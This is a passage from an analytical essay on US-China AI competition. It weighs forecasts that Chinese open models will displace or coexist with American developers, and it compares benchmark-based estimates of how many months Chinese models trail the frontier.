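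The 95–5 split the investor predicts would be less damaging than it sounds. On OpenRouter, closed models process 22% of the tokens but earn nearly three-quarters of the money, so an average closed token brings in about ten times as much as an open one. If that ratio held and the closed share fell to 5% of tokens, closed models would still get about a third of the spending. Total spending would only have to slightly more than double for them to earn as much as they do now. American developers would fare worse if cheap competition also drove down the price of the last 5%, as happened in the final stage of the steel story but has not yet happened in AI.

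Distrust of Chinese suppliers also protects American developers. Lambert, in *Interconnects*, wrote in 2025 that people "vastly underestimate" how many companies cannot use Qwen and DeepSeek. Some rules also stop companies from sending certain data to Chinese servers. Open weights partly address these problems because American companies can host the models. Together AI's *Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro API* (2026) offers Kimi at $2 and $10, the same as Moonshot's own price, so customers can use the model without dealing with Moonshot. This does not help companies that worry about the model itself, such as a bias toward the Chinese government's views. Governments could also ban Chinese models outright. Distrust will be most common among banks, hospitals and defense contractors, which rarely buy through a marketplace like OpenRouter. The 58% figure for American companies therefore probably overstates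 how willing American business as a whole is to use Chinese models.

When a customer uses Kimi through Together AI, however, Together AI makes the sale. *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 26 providers of Kimi K3 in October. The cheapest charged $0.652 per million input tokens, while Moonshot's own price was around $3, judging by its later cut of about a third. Publishing the weights thus created competitors who had none of Moonshot's research costs to recover. Their low prices hurt American developers, but they also make it harder for Moonshot to pay for a successor and could even bankrupt the company.

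State support could change that, since a subsidized developer can outlast competitors who need to make a profit. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* argues that Chinese industrial policy probably plays a part but that outsiders cannot tell how much the laboratories depend on it. The essay also raises a problem with expecting cheap models to displace expensive ones. If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, they are "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp", and bankrupting the American companies would remove the source of their progress. Chinese developers would then have to pay for the most expensive research themselves, or their models would stop improving.

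Some Chinese developers already act as if giving models away does not pay. Alibaba has kept Qwen4-Max closed. Moonshot sold Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before publishing the weights, and MiniMax plans to wait weeks before releasing M4's. Even a short delay makes the developer the only seller of its newest model when customers will pay the most for it. Moonshot is also developing both a cheap Flash model and a larger flagship, though the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) doubts that it has enough chips for both.

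Chinese developers would earn more by closing their best models, but they would lose much of what makes them so threatening to American competitors. American hosts could no longer offer the models, so customers would have to send their data to the Chinese developer or one of its partners. Prices would probably rise too, and a Chinese company selling a closed model at American prices would no longer be a low-end competitor, though it might still be a strong one.

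American companies can also sell cheap open models. Thinking Machines, a startup led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released one in the same week as Kimi K3. Amazon's Ergo processed 2.5 trillion tokens in its first week on OpenRouter, half as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Displacement also means losing every American frontier developer, so cheap models would have to drive out not only OpenAI and Anthropic but also Google, Amazon and Meta, which have large businesses that do not depend on selling models. Those three might still decide that frontier research is a bad investment, but they would not be forced out as quickly as a company that depends on selling them.

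### Overtaking at the frontier

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known person to argue that China could build better AI. For years he warned that China might win the AI race and that export controls had backfired (The Straits Times, *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window*, 2026). In July 2026 he told Bloomberg that China may train more AI specialists each year than all other countries combined. He said people are the most important ingredient, so China is bound to produce excellent AI (IT之家, *黄仁勋：中国AI注定崛起，原因只有一个*, 2026).

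Nvidia has billions of dollars at stake in this argument, because it wants to sell chips to China and export controls look pointless if China will succeed anyway. Huang told Bloomberg that great researchers find answers whatever their resources, but if so, chips matter less than Nvidia's customers seem to think. In the July interview, he expected both countries to keep advancing, rather than one displacing the other, and wanted Americans to keep learning from Chinese researchers.

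Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, has gone further, saying that China will very likely lead AI at some point and that an American ban on its models would not prevent it, according to a headline in 每经网's *黄仁勋：杰出的人才总会找到出色的答案 中国注定会产出卓越的AI技术* (2026). In 2025 the Chinese government published a plan to lead AI by the end of the decade, with massive funding, according to *What the interrogation of Jensen Huang is really all about* (2026). The plan makes it unlikely that Beijing would let all of its developers fail, but it is weak evidence that they will overtake American ones.

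The number of engineering graduates overstates China's advantage because some of them leave to work in the United States. Huang himself said he was happy to have so many Chinese researchers in Silicon Valley. China's advantage would grow if American immigration policy became stricter or these researchers felt less welcome, since Chinese developers would gain the people their American competitors lost.

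Electricity is the more distinctive Chinese strength. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and has been adding power plants much faster. A data center full of less efficient chips uses more power for the same amount of computing, but a country with plenty of power can tolerate that. American developers have better chips, but their grid cannot connect new supply quickly. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, includes this problem among the physical limits on AI. If China could make enough chips before the United States fixed its grid, China might end up with more compute.

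China also dominates the supply of several raw materials. Akimitsu measures how concentrated each part of the supply chain is by adding up the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, scores close to 9,800, and almost all of it comes from China. Rare-earth processing scores 8,100. The risk to American developers is that China might stop selling these materials altogether. Higher prices would hardly affect the cost of a chip, because each chip needs so little of the materials.

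But the same index shows why China's power plants have not given it a lead. The machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000, the maximum, because one Dutch company makes them all. Export controls keep them out of China. Advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, scores 8,100, and a Taiwanese company does nearly 90% of it. Electricity cannot substitute for either, and MiniMax had to design M4 around shortages of processors and memory.

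Chinese developers have come close to the frontier. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google at the time and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, with 58, as Willison noted. Axios had already treated Kimi K3 as a sign of how fast an American lead can shrink, because it appeared only ten weeks after Amodei had put China six to 12 months behind. But Amodei was talking about the most dangerous hacking abilities, and Kimi K3's results came from other benchmarks, so the results and his estimate could both be right. Matching earlier American models with fewer chips is impressive. To overtake American developers, Chinese developers would have to keep improving with nobody ahead to copy, and they have not yet had the chance to show whether they can.

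## The case that both countries will keep leading developers

Both cases for displacement depend on an advantage in one area spreading to others. In one, more chips lead to better models and then to military power; in the other, lower prices win customers and eventually the technical lead. People who expect coexistence doubt this for different reasons. Some think each country can keep a lead in a different part of AI. Others think leads in AI do not last, or that having the best model is becoming less valuable because customers can easily switch to another. These reasons partly conflict, and not all of them imply that both countries will keep a frontier developer.

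### Each country ahead in something different

Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy until 2023, made the best-known forecast of a divided outcome in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). He separates the competition into advanced models, chips and data centers, influence over the technology and standards the world uses, and AI in physical things such as robots, factories and weapons. By his figures, American companies control roughly 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies around 10%, which lets American companies train larger models and serve more customers. But he thinks the best Chinese models are already almost as good as American ones for drafting, translation, routine code and customer service. The American lead in compute therefore does little to stop China from selling cheaper AI abroad or building it into machines.

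Kahl concludes that the most plausible result is "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity". American companies would stay ahead in advanced services, while Chinese companies would spread slightly weaker technology around the world and apply it in industry. Later OpenRouter figures fit this forecast well, since Chinese models handle most of the traffic while American companies take most of the money.

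One of Kahl's reasons has held up less well. He thought a divided outcome had become more likely in December 2025, when President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. But the Chinese government made its companies seek permission to buy the chips. According to Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Nvidia appeared to have sold none by the spring of 2026. Moonshot still released Kimi K3 a few months later, so Kahl's forecast probably never depended much on the H200.

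Kahl would be wrong if one country led in both halves. This could happen if a Chinese company sold the best coding agent to Western banks, or if cheap American models like Amazon's Ergo pushed Chinese ones out of poorer countries while American factories caught up in robotics. He would also be wrong if the areas were closely connected, for example if the best models could design robots that made China's manufacturing experience unimportant.

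Kahl had sounded more worried in 2025, when he and Mitre described five races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* and warned that the United States could win at the frontier and still lose the wider contest. They quoted David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, who said the United States would have won if 80% of the world used American technology and lost if 80% used Chinese technology, and Kahl's divided world falls between those outcomes.

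Kahl's forecast could come true without both countries keeping leading developers. China might lead in robots and inexpensive models for years while its best general-purpose model fell 18 months behind the best American one. Kahl would still call that bipolar, but China would have no frontier developer left. Predicting that both countries will keep leading developers also requires a reason to expect Chinese models to stay close to American ones.

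### Leads that do not last

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that knowledge about AI leaks so easily that a leader often speeds up its followers. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's Llama models, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how R1 had done so well.

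Their most important example is the reasoning model o1. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors learned from o1's release alone, in September 2024, that a long-discussed idea worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson add that AI products have few network effects, meaning that a model does not become much more useful to one customer when others use it too. An early leader therefore cannot rely on its existing customers to keep competitors out.

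Proponents of this view expect companies to keep competing on price, speed and reliability as well as intelligence, with no permanent winner. Strong evidence against this view would be a major advance in one country that the other could not reproduce for two or three years, or a capability gap that grew through several rounds of releases.

Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the lithography machines that print advanced chips. They consider AI different because those leads rest on factories, capital and manufacturing skills that nobody can learn from a paper. But AI developers need chips, and China is short of chips largely because it lacks those lithography machines. The argument is therefore much better at explaining why Chinese developers have the right ideas than at showing whether they will have enough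 compute to use them.

The professors are mainly defending safety regulation against politicians who say that any delay would hand victory to China. Their case for regulation depends only on a few months' lead being worth less than those politicians think, not on both countries staying at the frontier.

### Whether models are becoming interchangeable

Alvin Graylin, who wrote the Asia Society essay that mentions the H200, spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China. He argues that models are becoming commodities, products so alike that buyers care mainly about price. In 2025, the most popular model in Cursor, a programming tool that lets users choose among several models, changed nearly every month. The Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year in 2026 came within a few percent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price. Graylin reasons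 that if good models are cheap and plentiful, the advantage goes to whoever uses them most widely. He expects several winners and no lasting leader, with many developing countries building their own AI projects on Chinese open models.

He also describes Chinese companies as competing with each other far more than they cooperate against the United States. If so, a single shock is unlikely to close them all. MiniMax earns roughly 70% of its revenue from API sales abroad, while Zhipu gets more than 60% from installing models on business customers' own machines, so a foreign ban on Chinese APIs would hurt MiniMax badly but Zhipu much less.

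The evidence that models are interchangeable is weaker than it looks. Cursor's users change models every month, which suggests that they notice which one is best. If they thought all models were alike, they would choose the cheapest and stay with it. Customers on OpenRouter also still pay far more per token for closed models, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is only 50% cheaper than Claude Opus 5.5. The premium for the best model has lasted so far, and if it continues, it would refute Graylin's premise.

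His conclusion could still be right. Two countries can sell different products to different customers, as in Kahl's forecast. If their models were completely interchangeable, coexistence might be harder, since no developer would earn enough from a new model to pay for the next one.

Graylin thinks American policy treats AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does. He prefers the stag hunt as a model, at least for the commercial side of the rivalry. In that game, two hunters can catch a stag together and both eat for a month, or each can catch a hare alone and eat for a week, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Graylin says the United States is pursuing superintelligence, the stag, alone, while China collects hares by using ordinary AI in factories, hospitals and schools.

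The stag hunt argument depends on the rule that nobody can catch the stag alone. People who believe in a decisive strategic advantage think one country can. If a hunter could catch the stag alone, he would have two months of food, and hunting it would be the better choice whatever the other hunter did. Choosing which rule to use requires first deciding whether a decisive advantage is possible, so the game can't resolve that disagreement.

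### What Chinese officials and developers expect

Chinese official statements combine self-reliance with sharing. In 2025 Xi Jinping called for "independent, controllable, and collaborative" AI hardware and software (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’*, 2026). That July, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan and the United States published a plan for winning the AI race. Graylin notes that neither plan mentions the other country. A year later China was promoting an "AI for all" initiative, which ZN.ua, citing Bloomberg, described as a challenge to American efforts to contain China (*Ініціатива Китаю “ШІ для всіх” кидає виклик стратегії США*, 2026).

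Sharing AI with poorer countries also wins users for Chinese companies, so China's motives may not be purely generous. Its goal of independence matters more to whether both countries keep leading developers, because a government that wants its own chips and software is trying to make sure that no foreign embargo can displace its developers.

Chinese researchers have been franker about their chances. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, a moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translated the answers:

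- Yao Shunyu of Tencent, who used to work at OpenAI, thought the probability "quite high". He said it depended on whether China could make its own lithography machines, develop a stronger market for business software and find more people willing to take risks in research.
- Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said 20% and called that very optimistic. He guessed that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much compute. American laboratories spent a huge amount of it on new research, while serving customers used up most of his.
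- Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, gave no number. Earlier in the day he had said that the gap might still be widening. Most American models were closed, he pointed out, and Chinese developers' work on open ones made them feel good without narrowing the gap as much as they imagined.

Lin remarked that people are not supposed to be discouraging on such an occasion, so his 20% estimate may be generous. Tang's company had just gone public, which gave him good reason to sound confident, so his pessimism is more credible. But the question was about leading, and a company can survive for decades without leading. Nobody on the panel suggested that Chinese developers would drop out.

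Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, gave investors a longer account of his expectations in May 2026, and a transcript leaked in July. Huxiu published it with a warning that the text came from speech-recognition software and that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. An institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for the contents, according to *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026).

According to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), Liang put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the United States, with a twentieth of the compute. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) gives the range as six to 18 months for China as a whole and says Liang blamed a shortage of compute rather than talent. A company more than a year behind would not count as a frontier developer. Liang spoke two months before Kimi K3 came out, and because he was raising money, he had some reason to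 say that he lacked only the money for chips. Still, his estimate suggests that the whole gap may be larger than Moonshot's three-month lag on published tests.

Liang did not expect anyone to win outright. He said AI is so big that a company trying to keep all the gains would be left behind by history. He thought China could become the world's largest supplier of AI, at lower prices than foreign companies charge. He also said that China had too many companies building basic models and that their number was bound to shrink. Both countries could still have leading developers after that consolidation, as long as at least one Chinese frontier developer survives.

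Liang also addressed the problem that other companies can sell a developer's open model for less than the developer does. DeepSeek sets its prices to recover the cost of its equipment in ten months, which he described as roughly a sixfold return. The figures match if the equipment lasts about five years. He said outside hosts have higher costs and can't make money at that price, so DeepSeek loses no money by publishing the weights. Moonshot charged more for Kimi K3, and many hosts undercut it. If Liang is right, a Chinese developer can afford to keep publishing its weights, but only if it runs its models more efficiently than everyone else and accepts a lower profit than it could get.

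### Kai-Fu Lee's two worlds

Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google's business in China, has been predicting coexistence since 2018. He now invests in Chinese AI companies and runs one, 01.AI, so he gains if others share his confidence in them. Axios' *The future of U.S.-China tech fiefdoms* (2018) reported his original view that American and Chinese technology companies lived in "parallel universes". Each group would keep its home market and expand into different parts of the world, so they would rarely compete directly. In *The Great AI Duopoly*, an interview with Gardels, Lee predicted that in a decade North America, Europe and Australia would use American technology, while Southeast Asia, Africa and part of South America would use Chinese technology. He said the two sides could coexist and learn from each other.

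Lee predicted that China would take the lead in AI within five years, according to The Register's *China will overtake America as leading AI superpower, warns ex-Google Beijing bigwig* (2018). In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, he argued that deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data, was the only real breakthrough in the history of AI, and he assumed that no second one was coming soon. Progress would then depend on data and competent engineers, and China had more of both. He conceded that this assumption might well be wrong and that the United States would probably lead if another breakthrough came. Large language models were arguably that breakthrough, and American companies were clearly ahead when the five years ended in 2023.

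Kai-Fu Lee told The Wire China that he founded 01.AI because the world was dividing into parallel universes and someone needed to build generative AI for China. In 01.AI's *彭博社对话李开复* (2025), he guessed that the industry might end up with three winners in China and four in the United States. By October 2025, he was dividing the competition more by field than by region. VentureBeat's *Kai-Fu Lee's brutal assessment* reports that he said Chinese companies were the furthest ahead in affordable humanoid robots.

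By September 2026, Lee was describing one world market divided mainly by price. According to 凤凰网's *李开复：中国AI将赢得全球覆盖战，靠开源和极致效率* (2026), he compared American developers to Apple and Chinese developers to Android, and said Chinese models matched the best performance of six months earlier for a third of the price. He expects Chinese models to reach more of the world, especially poorer countries.

Open weights have partly merged the separate worlds. In 2018 Lee thought Americans would be too worried about their data to use Chinese services. Now they can run Chinese models on American servers, and many do. Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026) explains that governments will find it hard to separate the markets again because, although they can restrict chips and chipmaking machines, nobody can recall a model that people around the world have already downloaded.

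This makes Lee's current forecast riskier than his first one, in which the two countries' companies did not compete for customers. Companies that sell to the same programmers can take each other's customers, and one country's companies might lose.

Lee also told Fortune in November that Chinese companies are "born to make money" and care less about reaching AGI first. Liang, by contrast, says DeepSeek is pursuing AGI and treats commercial products as by-products. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026) reports that he is likely to keep the best models open. The companies Lee describes would presumably stop developing frontier models if the work were no longer profitable, while companies like Liang's might continue at a loss for as long as their investors let them.

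### If AI does the research

All the evidence for coexistence comes from a period when people did most of the research. Ideas spread because researchers published papers, changed jobs and released products that others could study. A company whose AI systems make the discoveries could keep them, along with its best models, inside its own data centers. It might also improve those models faster than anyone else could copy them.

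Arbel and Tokson reply that recursive self-improvement gives a lasting lead only if progress becomes exponential, and they expect diminishing returns instead. Each tenfold increase in compute has tended to bring a similar gain. If that continues, a country that always has seven times as much compute as its rival, as in Kahl's figures, stays ahead by a roughly constant amount. They expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to limit progress, and they think competitors will catch up soon after their own systems start improving themselves.

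The China analyst Dan Wang, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, replies more simply that Chinese laboratories are close enough to reach superintelligence soon after an American one does. In his view, the United States would then lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb, unless its advantage was decisive immediately. Liang accepts more of the objection than either of them. He thinks that once models can keep learning after their training ends, they will be able to develop their own successors, and he plans to get DeepSeek to that point despite its shortage of chips.

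These replies are plausible, but Arbel and Tokson assume that the leader will have slowed down by the time its competitors reach the same stage, and nobody knows whether it will. Their best example of a leak also depended on OpenAI releasing o1, and a company that feared imitation might keep its best model private. It would give up a great deal of revenue by doing so, though, and its American competitors might not hold theirs back. Amodei dates the recent acceleration to about the summer of 2026, and Moonshot was still only about three months behind in December. That slightly strengthens the case for coexistence, but it covers only a few months.

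### Second place for an economist and for a general

If China stayed six months behind the United States permanently, both countries would still have several companies selling useful models, with enough competition to keep prices down. But China might lose any war in which the newest AI mattered. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that for years people talked about an AI race without making clear whether they meant the economic contest or the military one.

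In *The Great AI Game*, a policy analysis supported by Austria's defense ministry, Johannes Späth (2026) argues that most countries can manage without frontier models because open models catch up within months. But he calls the contest between the United States and China "genuinely first-past-the-post", like an election in which the runner-up gets nothing. He thinks better models, along with compute and talent, will help decide which of the two dominates the world.

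The history of the atomic bomb supports both views. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute notes that it mattered enormously who built the first bomb during the Second World War. It is less clear that coming second, third or even fourth made as much difference in the Cold War. A country that stays behind its rival may therefore be safe in a long rivalry but lose a total war.

How much a six-month gap matters also depends on how fast armed forces adopt new models. Graylin says that approval for the most sensitive American military uses can take more than 12 months, and he cites reports that planners of the 2026 operations against Iran used a version of Claude that was 20 months old. If such delays are typical, a country with slightly worse models but faster procurement could have the military that uses better AI, except perhaps in hacking.

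Acting on the general's view could also end the coexistence that the economist sees. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* suggests that China might attempt limited strikes or cyberattacks on American data centers and chip factories to stop the United States from building superintelligence. China's government could decide that second place was intolerable even if Chinese developers were profitable and only months behind.

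## How far Chinese models have trailed American ones, and why they keep catching up

Measurements published in 2026 put the best Chinese models from under two months to about eight months behind the best American ones. Nearly all of these measurements use the same short calculation, but with different models, tests and dates.

### From scores to months

The gap is the time since the leading side first had a model that scored as well as the trailing side's best model does now.

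Raschka measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag on December 3, 2026, using an Artificial Analysis index that puts old and new models on one scale. Kimi scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach that level, and it came out on September 1, so Kimi was 93 days behind. The leader by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, but its score doesn't affect the calculation.

The result depends heavily on the date:

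| Date in 2026 | Event | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| September 1 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 | |
| October 23 | Moonshot starts selling Kimi K3.1 Pro | 52 days |
| November 4 | Moonshot publishes the weights | 64 days |
| December 3 | Raschka does the calculation | 93 days |

After a release, the gap grows by one day every day, then drops suddenly when another model beats the old score. So news stories written the week after a big Chinese release nearly always report a small gap. An average over many months is more informative.

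People often want to know instead how long China will take to match today's best American model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated both figures in July, just after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Looking backward, trend lines fitted to Epoch AI's capability index put China about six months behind. Looking forward, they projected that China would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, launched in April 2026, in March 2027, a gap of 11 months. The two figures would be equal if China followed the same curve as the United States with a fixed delay, but the forward gap is longer when the leader is pulling away. The forward gap is also a forecast, and scaling01's 90% range ran from under nine months to more than 14.

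### The record since 2023

Tracking the gap over several years means comparing models that were never given the same tests. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, judges Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, by four tests from that time, some of which use simple multiple-choice questions. The best models now answer nearly all such questions correctly, so those tests would show no gap between them.

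Epoch AI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) solve this problem with a method from school examinations. They treat models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimate how capable each model is and how difficult each task is from all the results together. In CAISI's version, the chance that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI reports capability on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of success. In April 2026 it gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. GPT-5.5 therefore had about 12 times the odds, so it would solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

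Two groups track hacking ability separately. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests, which it described in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, used a cybersecurity version of the capability index and found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the best open model in October.

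| Source | Period | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | Chinese and American models | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open and closed models | 3 on average |
| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | Open and closed models | 4 on average |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models, Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
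| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| AISI | Most of 2025 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | October 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | About 3 |

The gap shrank a great deal between 2023 and early 2025. Graylin says estimates once put it at 12 to 14 months, and the longest gap in Epoch's series is 14 months. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 found a similar narrowing on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.26% in January 2024 and by 1.70% in February 2025.

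Since then, the gap in months has not clearly narrowed or widened. Epoch's average for open models rose slightly. AISI's estimate for hacking fell, but in December its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said the gap had "broadly held" since July. Raschka's figures show the gap shrinking across three of the most successful releases. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. The gap was longer in the quiet stretches between these releases.

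Extrapolating from one index is risky. Mozilla, which promotes open models, compared open and closed models using data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks they can complete. Closed models could complete tasks about 1.74 times as long. Their task length doubles every 5.5 months, so open models were 4.4 months behind. Open models were doubling theirs every 3.9 months and would catch up in about 11 months if both rates continued.

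Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, made a similar extrapolation from Artificial Analysis' main index in June and found that the gap between open and closed models would reach zero on December 3, 2026. Dborin did not believe this result, repeated the calculation for 18 of the firm's benchmarks, and found that the average gap had stayed just under five months for the whole period. On December 3, Raschka put the gap at 93 days, using another of the firm's indexes.

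Chinese models have fallen further behind since October when the gap is measured by score rather than in months. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all of the top ten places on Artificial Analysis' main index on December 8. The best Chinese model, MiniMax M4, was twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Claude Fable 5.2. The gap had been four points in January. Part of the change comes from a new version of the index, which gives non-public questions 60% of the weight and complex agent tasks 55%. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October and would still be ahead of M4 if the scale had not changed. But the new scale doesn't explain all of the change, because the gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

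These figures are compatible with Raschka's three-month lag, because the leader has sped up and the same lag now means a larger gap in points than it did in the summer. Raschka's dates imply that the best public score rose by less than 14 points in the 12 weeks before Claude Fable 5.1 came out, and by more than 31 in the ten weeks after. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, likewise reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index, above the earlier trend.

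In hacking, a large gap between American and Chinese models can appear and then shrink quickly. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gave Kimi K3's overall score as 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. American models had made some of their largest jumps in hacking that spring. By October, Moonshot had Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found about as good as Anthropic's June model, Claude Mythos 5, on three simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one.

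None of the table's measurements since 2025 puts China more than a year behind the United States, although Liang Wenfeng himself guessed that DeepSeek was. On Raschka's measure, the gap would reach a year in September 2027 only if nobody had released a better open model than Kimi K3.1 Pro by then.

### Why the estimates disagree

Several of these sources compare open models with closed ones, so they can overstate China's lag. For example, M4 was the highest-ranked Chinese model on Artificial Analysis' index in December, but Raschka's calculation excludes it because MiniMax had not yet published its weights.

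The choice of tests makes a bigger difference. DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro put it level with American models released about two months earlier, while CAISI put it level with GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included two sets of questions that developers could not have trained on. These were some of the scores:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
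|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond, public) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Contest mathematics (OTIS-AIME, public) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified, public) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench, private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |

One explanation is that DeepSeek tuned its model to the public tests, for example by training on many similar problems, which developers everywhere have some incentive to do. The other is that the public tests have become too easy. When every model scores above 90%, even a much better model can score only slightly higher. CAISI's private tests were also harder, so the table can't separate the two explanations. In either case, the private tests are a better guide to how a model will handle a new and difficult job. CAISI may be biased because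 it belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. But it also published evidence in DeepSeek's favor, finding that V4 Pro cost less to run than the closest comparable American model on five of seven tests. In separate 2025 evaluations, NIST, CAISI's parent agency, also placed DeepSeek behind the best American models, and CAISI placed Kimi K2 Thinking behind them.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 with results from 35 tests, in which it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 noticed that none of the 35 covered hacking, very long documents or advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model. The choice of tests also explains why Kimi K3 could be less than two months behind on one index and about five months behind on another. The first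 index gave 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding tasks, which Kimi does well.

Percentages are even easier to misread. In October 2026, the state-owned newspaper China Daily reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that Chinese models were only about 3% behind, the smallest gap on record. A 3% gap could represent a year of progress on a test where most models score above 90%, or a week on a new and difficult one.

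Random error also makes the size of the gap less certain than most headlines suggest. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. But Kimi's confidence interval runs from 148.4 to 159.3. With a score at the bottom of that range, its nearest American equivalent would be GPT-5, released eight months before it, and with a score at the top it would have been ahead of every American model then on public sale. The interval probably overstates the uncertainty about the gap, because an error in the index is likely to shift American and Chinese scores together. Even so, a difference of one or two months between estimates means very little.

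These measurements cover only models that developers have released or let someone test. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, selected partners got it on April 7, and the public could first use a model of about the same ability, Claude Fable 5, on June 9. Counting Mythos Preview from the day Anthropic's staff had it would therefore have added as much as three and a half months to the gap that spring. Chinese developers have unreleased models too, so the true increase is probably smaller. scaling01 thinks that more thorough safety testing delays American releases by perhaps a month more than Chinese ones.

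### How followers keep up with fewer chips

Chinese developers have stayed this close with far less compute. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The essay proposes that a good explanation of how they keep up must involve something that helps followers more than leaders, since an idea that makes everyone's training twice as efficient leaves a tenfold advantage unchanged.

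Published research helps developers in both countries. More than 40% of the world's AI papers come from researchers in China, by Graylin's figures, and Chinese developers usually publish a detailed paper with each major model. OpenAI can read about DeepSeek's more efficient reinforcement learning method as easily as Alibaba can. Companies in each country can also build on open-weight models from the other. The American company Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2 coding model on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Within China, though, open weights also help weaker developers study stronger developers' models, so one company's failure is less likely to leave the country without a frontier developer.

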